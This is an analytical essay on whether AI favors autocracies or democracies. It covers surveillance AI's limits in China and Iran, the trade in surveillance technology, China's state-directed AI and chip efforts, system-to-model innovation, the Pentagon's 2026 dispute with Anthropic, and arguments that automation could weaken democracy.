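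The mechanism is plausible, but the essay contains little direct evidence that AI has had this effect. Its main Chinese examples involve officials hiding facts from their superiors. Authorities in Wuhan concealed the first COVID-19 cases, and officials elsewhere moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the poverty statistics. Neither required machine learning. However, Xi Jinping had credited big data and AI for the success of the antipoverty campaign, so the second example does show that more technology had not stopped officials from hiding facts.

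The essay is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, because police software can prevent a march while leaving the government ignorant of why people wanted to march. Farrell and colleagues accept that surveillance may work in the short term, and the Chinese data cover only a few years. They also warn democracies not to welcome an autocrat's errors, since a misinformed government could cause a famine or start a war.

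### False alarms and failed control

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) add a statistical argument in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A program that predicts who might threaten the regime has to flag people above some level of risk. If officials set that level low, police harass many harmless people, who may turn against the government, but if they set it high, police miss real opponents.

Real opponents are also rare. In one of their examples, a program scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is 99 percent accurate. If that means it judges 99 percent of each group correctly, it will find nearly all ten threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The probability that a flagged person is a real threat is then

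$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, but greater accuracy does. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the program would flag only about 100 innocent people along with the ten threats, and police could investigate all 110. A ruthless government might also tolerate many more mistakes, especially if fear of being wrongly flagged kept everyone else quiet. Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they argue that people learn to avoid whatever the program looks for, and that local officials distort the data it learns from. A better model would not fix either problem. They also concede that AI is good at identifying people already on file, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human officers.

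Their cases show that surveillance can fail badly. During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people green, yellow or red health codes that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest. This was deliberate abuse, not a prediction error, but it gave people good reason to distrust the system. Protests against lockdowns spread to several cities that November, and the government relaxed many of its rules in December.

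After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. Women kept defying the code, and in January 2026 millions of people joined an uprising in all 31 provinces. The regime survived through violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

Dissent has continued in China as well. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite China Dissent Monitor figures showing that recorded incidents are still rising. They add that people sometimes notice a censored post because it has disappeared. But they also describe how authorities in Xinjiang combine biometric data, phone tracking and risk scores to control the Uyghur population on a scale that was previously impossible.

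These cases show that AI does not give autocrats total control. They are weak evidence that it doesn't help them at all because, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge, protests might have been more common without it. *AI-tocracy* estimates how much more common, so it is better evidence on whether surveillance reduces local unrest. It cannot show whether surveillance would save a regime in a national crisis.

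### Who buys and sells surveillance AI

Carrozza and colleagues suspect that AI helps aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China added its digital tools to a network of neighborhood committees, party officials and local police stations that it had built over decades. A government without such a network can now buy much of the technology as a package. Myanmar's military rulers have an obvious use for it, but democratic and partly democratic governments, including those of Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, are interested too.

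In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) measured this trade by collecting 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, but the United States followed closely with 215. Germany came second to China in deals for "smart city" systems, by 124 to 158. The average importing country had the following number of deals:

| Source of the technology | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
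|---|---:|---:|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI in total, perhaps because they are richer. But weak democracies and autocracies bought more of it relative to their imports of other advanced technology, and they were more likely to buy it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. These purchases coincided with a decline in their political institutions. The economists found no such decline in electoral institutions when mature democracies bought Chinese systems.

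This pattern does not prove that the technology caused the decline. Leaders who are already weakening democracy may simply want better surveillance, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) points out. The data also come largely from company announcements, and American firms might keep quiet about sales to autocrats. But the economists got similar results when they left American exports out of their comparisons between China and other sellers.

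In *The New Fire*, Buchanan and Imbrie count innovation among the strengths of democracies, but companies in democracies also invent and sell surveillance tools, sometimes to autocracies. One American company publicly announced a deal with Kuwait, for example. Shared norms would help only if they also restrained these companies. Carrozza and colleagues therefore want democratic governments to define which uses of face recognition are permissible and to press technology companies on human rights.

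### Objections the book can and cannot answer

Qi argues in *AI Favors Autocracy, But Democracies Can Still Fight Back* that autocracies have an absolute advantage in data because they disregard human rights. Buchanan and Imbrie can answer most of this with the 2020 finding that data are valuable only for particular uses. Siddarth (2023), reviewing a book by the defense analyst Paul Scharre in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, reports Scharre's further reply that China restricts data collection by companies more strictly than the United States does. Qi's claim still holds for face recognition, where police data did help Chinese firms. Qi's remedy is export controls on chips, which Imbrie had already proposed. Qi adds that if AI ends up favoring autocrats, democracies will have their own inaction to blame.

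Ringquist observes that many countries have not chosen the American model for using AI. Buchanan and Imbrie could reply that a country can buy Chinese cameras without copying China's system of government, as mature democracies have done. This reply is less convincing for weak democracies, where such purchases have coincided with political decline. Leaders who want surveillance to help them stay in power have little reason to adopt norms that would limit it, however innovative the United States may be.

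Voorhees welcomes the book as a corrective to alarmism but doubts its recommendations. He says the United States has tried some of the proposed education and immigration changes before, and that other proposals are politically impractical. This objection is the hardest to answer because the book's conclusion holds only if democracies choose well. It does not apply to all of Imbrie's ideas, since Washington did adopt chip controls. But the United States will gain little from an advantage that requires immigration reform if Congress will not pass it.

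Voorhees also thinks Buchanan and Imbrie understate Xi's difficulties, which he believes could easily prevent China from becoming the innovator Xi wants. They could accept this criticism and keep their conclusion, since a weaker China would make it more likely. Whether Voorhees was right depends on how Chinese AI developers have performed since 2022.

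## State mobilization against open innovation, 2022 to 2026

Chinese companies went on to build strong AI models, despite the difficulties Voorhees foresaw for Xi. In April 2026, the best of these models trailed the leading American ones by "several months or more," according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a House committee. In state mobilization, a government directs money, companies, data and people toward a national goal. How much this helped the Chinese companies is disputed. If it helped a great deal, democracies may have to choose between copying China and falling behind.

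### The case for central direction

A government like China's can pay for projects that lose money for decades. China has been trying to build a chip industry since the 1990s, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of that industry by 2030. A venture capital fund, which usually has to repay its investors within about ten years, would have stopped funding such an effort long ago.

The Chinese government can also push a technology into many organizations at once. Its "AI Plus" initiative aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, research, schools and government offices. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots, an expense that a robot maker might not want to bear alone. Electricity may be the best example. American AI companies warn that they will run short of power for data centers, while China added more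 than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. About 80 percent of that was solar and wind, which produce well below their capacity most of the time, but Chan says China has added as much capacity in four years as the entire American grid has.

Buchanan and Imbrie describe another advantage for autocracies in *The New Fire*. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, with Google as one of its contractors. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Ringquist reports that the book contrasts the protest with military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian companies, research and data serve military needs, under which technology companies had to help. The contrast shows that the Pentagon could lose a supplier because the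 supplier's staff objected, but it is weaker evidence that China's army ended up with better software.

### What subsidies have bought

In their January 2020 brief, Imbrie and colleagues had doubted that state money would be spent well. China was putting tens of billions of dollars into AI through "guidance funds," which use government money to attract private investment. The authors warned that such a surge could distort the market and that the high valuations of Chinese AI start-ups might signal a bubble.

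They thought subsidies were especially ill-suited to chipmaking, because the industry moves fast and requires business sense and deep technical skill. China had spent nearly 20 years trying to match the x86 processor, the design used in most personal computers, and was still far behind. State campaigns in the 1990s had produced no chip manufacturer able to keep up with foreign leaders. SMIC, the most successful Chinese manufacturer, had limited officials' involvement in its early years. But the authors conceded that the Chinese model could work in the long term, because it combined state support with fierce competition among companies.

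Six years later, their doubts about chips have held up fairly well. Chinese companies did supply nearly 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90 percent or more of the market before 2023. But Washington had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips there, so the Chinese companies' share is weak evidence of their chips' quality. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay significantly behind Nvidia's. Chinese factories have to make advanced chips on older machines by repeating the printing step, which spoils many chips and raises the cost of the rest. But export controls keep better machines out of China, so nobody can tell how much the subsidies would have achieved without the controls.

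In AI models, the authors' concession looks more important than their doubts. They listed the companies Beijing had named to its AI "national team", including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba now makes some of China's leading models, but DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded after 2020, rose without that early designation. Competition seems to have contributed at least as much as official selection to China's progress in AI models.

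### Imbrie's case since 2024

In an interview with Bocconi University, whose press published the Italian edition of *The New Fire* in 2024, Imbrie said that democracies make mistakes but can correct them, because their leaders answer to citizens and hear a wider range of views when they make policy. He said democracies can also form partnerships that last longer and are less transactional than those of autocracies. But he called AI working for democracy "a proposition that citizens must prove together."

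Imbrie's point about correcting mistakes resembles Farrell and colleagues' argument that rulers who silence their critics then lack good information. His claim about partnerships has become less convincing, since by 2026 some allies feared that Washington might switch off their AI in a dispute. Because he says success depends on wise policy and active citizens, his overall claim is as hard to test as the book's conclusion.

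In July 2025, Schiestle and Imbrie made a more specific argument in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*. Jonah Schiestle is an engineering director and a graduate student at Georgetown. He and Imbrie distinguish a model, which turns inputs into outputs by rules it has usually learned in training, from a "compound AI system," which combines at least one model with other parts, such as a search engine or a second model. People usually assume that better models lead to better systems. Schiestle and Imbrie argue that better systems also lead to better models, and they call this system-to-model innovation.

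Their example is a self-driving car with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. To detect pedestrians, engineers can train a separate network for each sensor and combine the predictions, or train a single network on all the signals. Separate networks are easier to extend, because engineers can add a sensor without retraining everything else. If the new sensor helps, researchers may then design a single network that handles all the signals and detects objects faster, since its parts share their work. What engineers learned while equipping a car would then have led to the better model.

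Schiestle and Imbrie found several real cases:

- AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, merged them. It passed AlphaGo's level after 72 hours of training on four specialized chips, where AlphaGo had needed months and 48 chips, and then beat it 100 games to 0. The merger was only one reason, since the new program, like the later AlphaZero, also learned entirely from self-play.
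- Researchers at Google Brain found that language models solved some problems better when the user's request led them to work step by step. OpenAI later trained this habit into its o1 model, so users no longer had to ask for it.
- Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, learned to change a language model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity from outside. They then used what they had learned to train models that interrupt their own harmful answers, and started a company.

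Schiestle and Imbrie use electricity as a historical example. Factories were once laid out around a central source of power such as a steam engine. Electric motors let managers put machines wherever the work required, though many were slow to rearrange their factories. As managers made these changes, their demand for reliable power led to better generators, motors and controls. Schiestle and Imbrie also cite research on the first three industrial revolutions suggesting that countries gained more from spreading a new technology through the whole economy than from dominating the industry that invented it.

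The cases prove that the mechanism exists, but they are weaker evidence that it brings in many new contributors. DeepMind made both Go programs, and the step-by-step method passed from one leading laboratory to another. Only the safety research clearly began outside the big companies.

Schiestle and Imbrie advise governments to do three things. They should protect small developers, for example by subsidizing security tests that those developers cannot afford. They should diffuse AI by giving researchers and small companies access to models and the computing power needed to run them, and by funding training, such as at community colleges. And they should anticipate advances by tracking who is building useful systems, at home and abroad, as well as who has the biggest models.

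### Does wide use favor democracies?

Schiestle and Imbrie write that the advantage will go to "countries" that find and use system-level innovations faster and more thoroughly than their competitors, but they do not claim that these will be democracies. One could argue that democracies are better placed because people in free societies can experiment, publish and start companies without official approval, but some of the paper's evidence comes from China. Researchers with Ant Group, a Chinese company, combined the part of a system that finds documents with the part that writes the answer. DeepSeek announced a reasoning model in November 2024, about two months after OpenAI introduced o1, and Alibaba released one a week later.

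The electrical age did not clearly favor democracies or autocracies either. Germany, then a monarchy whose government did not answer to parliament, was among the leading countries in electrical technology. An autocracy can therefore benefit from this kind of innovation wherever it leaves engineers free to experiment, as China does in much of its commercial economy. It would lose out mainly in fields where officials fear what people might find or say.

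### The record to 2026

The best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, and Chan attributes the gap largely to computing power and money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Private wealth on this scale is an American strength, but the gap is also partly due to US export controls, which held Chinese developers back.

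The gap is also between only two countries, the United States and China. China's leading developers are ahead of those in every democracy except the United States, which counts against the view that political freedom produces good models. Chan says that copying other models through distillation cannot fully explain their progress. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way for models to process long texts with less computation, and other Chinese laboratories adopted it.

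China does best in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. CNAS's *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) puts the Chinese share of global AI workloads at 1 percent in late 2024 and 30 percent at the end of 2025. Such figures are uncertain because nobody can observe every model that people run on their own machines. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads, and developers have built more new versions from them. The American company Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

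This complicates any simple contrast between Chinese control and American openness. Most top American models are closed, while Chinese companies let outsiders study and modify theirs. If Schiestle and Imbrie are right, those outsiders may discover improvements that end up in the next Chinese models, although American developers can learn from published work too. But the downloads don't show that state direction works, since Chan describes open release as the companies' own strategy. They also don't show that users approve of China's government, since the models are free and perform well. American companies earn far more from their models.

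Beijing's plans should matter most for adoption in industry, but the evidence there is thin. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoids on their assembly lines. Robotics is also a key target of a new $138 billion state guidance fund. American companies lead in self-driving cars and have some of the best robot software, but Chan thinks they may struggle to manufacture at Chinese scale.

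The number of robots built is a poor measure of how much useful work they do. China's advantage in making them also comes from its battery, sensor and electric car industries, and democracies such as Japan and South Korea have strong manufacturers too. A test of the theory about diffusion would need data on how many companies in each country use AI every day and how much more they produce as a result. Chan's testimony has neither figure, so it cannot show which country is spreading AI more effectively.

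### How far the Pentagon could press Anthropic

Eight years after the Google protest, the U.S. government tried much harder to make an AI company cooperate. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and that fall demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of the company's Claude model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that the model was not safe for either.

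On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude companies on grounds such as possible spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, which would have come close to military-civil fusion. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a risk under two laws and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

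Two courts then disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The government had conceded, she noted, that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions by technical means or see directly how the military used Claude. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

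On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and feared that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations. The same two judges had stressed how unpredictable AI models are at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

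Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

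Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason to change suppliers, but a weaker one to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on civilian work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling would expose other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

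The case offers evidence both for and against Imbrie's argument. Anthropic publicly refused the military, sued it and won in one court, which a Chinese company could hardly expect to do. But the first final ruling took almost six months, the other designation still stood, and Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business. Such slow self-correction may not encourage the next company to refuse. The dispute also deprived the Pentagon of a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite." He said he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If so, competition gives the American military much of what China gets by compulsion.

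### Would automation remove the democratic advantage?

Imbrie assumes that a country benefits when many of its people can contribute and object. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, von Knebel (2026) suggests that this may stop being true. He argues that rulers often shared power because they needed soldiers for mass armies and educated workers for industry. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, and educated workers could bargain for more.

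Democracies then lasted partly because they performed well. They won more of their wars and handled information better than Soviet planners did. One study Imbrie cites found that income per person rose by about 20 percent after countries became democratic.

AI could weaken each of these reasons. Drones can replace soldiers, software can replace educated workers, and AI systems can do research for any government that has them. Rulers would then gain less by sharing power. If automation also concentrated wealth, the rich would have more to lose from voters who wanted to redistribute it. Von Knebel compares the result to the Gulf states, where oil income lets rulers provide for their citizens without giving them much say.

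Von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data. The evidence that democracies innovate more is also mixed. A study of 132 countries found that they do, but other studies found no link. He concentrates on transitions that rulers started or helped along, which probably makes rulers' calculations look more important than if he had given revolutions equal attention. If AI could do research equally well anywhere, democracies would lose any advantage in research, but autocracies would only draw level. He notes that automation might also erode autocracies' traditional strength in directing resources to mass production.

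Von Knebel thinks democracies' advantage in handling information is the one most likely to disappear, and he relies on Harari's idea that AI rewards whoever puts all the data in one place. Imbrie has a good answer to this part of the argument. The 2020 finding that data are useful only for particular tasks counts against Harari's idea, and so does the fact that officials in autocracies tend to hide bad news.

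Imbrie's answer on innovation holds only for a time. If models improve because many people adapt them to real work, a country still benefits from having many capable people who are free to experiment. But AI agents may also learn to adapt models, and an autocrat could then get innovation without giving people the freedom to experiment.

Imbrie says least about political power. In the Bocconi interview he stresses that people choose how AI develops and that citizens must stay engaged. Von Knebel fears that leaders will have less reason to listen to them. In the Anthropic dispute, a company tried to keep the military from using its model in autonomous weapons, and it could do so only because the military wanted the model. Ordinary citizens would have no product to withhold. They could still turn to elections and courts, but they would lack the bargaining power that, in von Knebel's account,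 helped many of them win the vote.
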